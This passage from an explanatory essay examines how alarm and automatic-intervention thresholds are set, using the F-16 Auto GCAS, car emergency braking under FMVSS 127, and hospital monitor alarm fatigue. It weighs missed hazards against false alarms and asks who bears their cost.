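1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or put the pilot in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.* The system must pull the aircraft away from the ground when the first two requirements allow it.

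Earlier designers had used height above the ground to judge whether a warning came too early. The Auto GCAS team instead used time, measured back from the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). All the system's errors, including those in its terrain map, its position sensors and its model of the aircraft, had to fit within the 1.5-second limit from the test dives. If these errors had required a larger margin, the system would have either annoyed pilots or risked hitting the ground.

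According to the programme manager, Auto GCAS activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare. By then, a pilot who is conscious and aware of the danger would normally have pulled up. Waiting therefore gives the system useful information, because a pilot who still has not acted is much more likely to be in a real emergency.

Acting so late requires a powerful fallback. Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. By a rough calculation, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, not counting the roll, and about 550 metres at 2 g. The jet descends 100 metres a second, so the 2 g pull-up would have to start about four seconds earlier, long before most fighter pilots would want it.

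That is a problem for small civil aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US aviation regulator, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a way to certify the system for these aircraft. Their experimental version could choose among several escape paths and caused few needless interventions in 53 flights, which suggests that turning away from a hill can partly make up for a weaker climb.

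### Saves, false pull-ups and the off switch

Before the Air Force fitted Auto GCAS to its F-16s, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If these were independent trials, they would support a failure rate below 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. But many of the pull-ups came from the same flights, and real emergencies may differ from planned dives. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also says the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, so its developers expect some misses. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

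There is much less evidence about false pull-ups. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) cites an unnamed test-squadron pilot who recalls three false pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours and says that many pilots complained early on about pull-ups during strafing runs. One pilot's recollection is weak evidence, but that rate is far below the San Francisco hospital monitors' rate of about 234 false alarms per 1,000 hours for the six heart rhythms alone.

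Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. Their trust matters because pilots can turn the system off. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust it too much might fly more recklessly.

Letting pilots override a recovery once it has begun is also risky. The test team originally allowed overrides at any time because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that an override of only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. Unlike an off switch, which lets a pilot disable the system before a flight where it would get in the way, an override can defeat the system when the aircraft has almost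 no height to spare.

### Needless braking and the US rule

Emergency braking also acts without waiting for a response, but a false alarm can startle the driver and endanger the car behind. Besides the steel-plate test, the US standard includes a test in which the car drives between two vehicles standing outside its path, which 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* calls the pass-through test. A system that brakes hard for every large metal object would fail this test.

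These tests can rule out two specific faults, but they can't show that needless braking is rare. The regulator's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance functions counted about one incident of phantom braking for every 27 cars. Many of the incidents happened on sunny roads with shadows, which neither test recreates. A fault that affects a typical car less than once in several years would also hardly ever appear in a few runs on a test track.

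The rule's future is not entirely settled. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA granted parts of several petitions for changes, clarified the requirements for warning signals, and corrected an error in a pedestrian test. A legal challenge followed in January 2025, but the court put it on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. The law firm Nelson Mullins writes in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case was still on hold after a government status report in March 2026, and that the September 2029 deadline, which is a year later for small manufacturers, remained in force.

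### Who pays and who sets the limit

| Monitor | Who pays for a false alarm | Can users stop it? | What determines the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitor | Nurses, and patients whose alarms wait | Yes, by silencing alarms or changing limits | Manufacturer's defaults, which hospitals and nurses can adjust |
| Auto GCAS | The pilot and the mission | Yes, with an off switch | Test flights that measured when pilots pull up |
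| Emergency brake | The driver and the traffic behind | Not established by the two tests | Manufacturer's design, with two false-activation tests |
| Review queue | Reviewers, and people harmed while alarms wait | The company can raise the threshold | Review time available each day |

The people who choose the alarm limit don't always have to respond to the false alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers deliberately set medical monitors in a way that produces many false alarms. This is understandable if a manufacturer expects more blame for a missed alarm than for a false one, but nurses have to answer the alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that answering alarms takes up 35 percent of an intensive care nurse's working time.

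The Auto GCAS developers had a strong reason to find out what pilots would tolerate, because an annoyed pilot could switch the system off. Hospitals could do the same by measuring how many alarms nurses can answer before their responses slow down, then setting alarm limits to match. But researchers still disagree about how to measure alarm fatigue, and nobody has established exactly how it grows with the number of alarms, so hospitals have no figure comparable to the pilots' 1.5 seconds.
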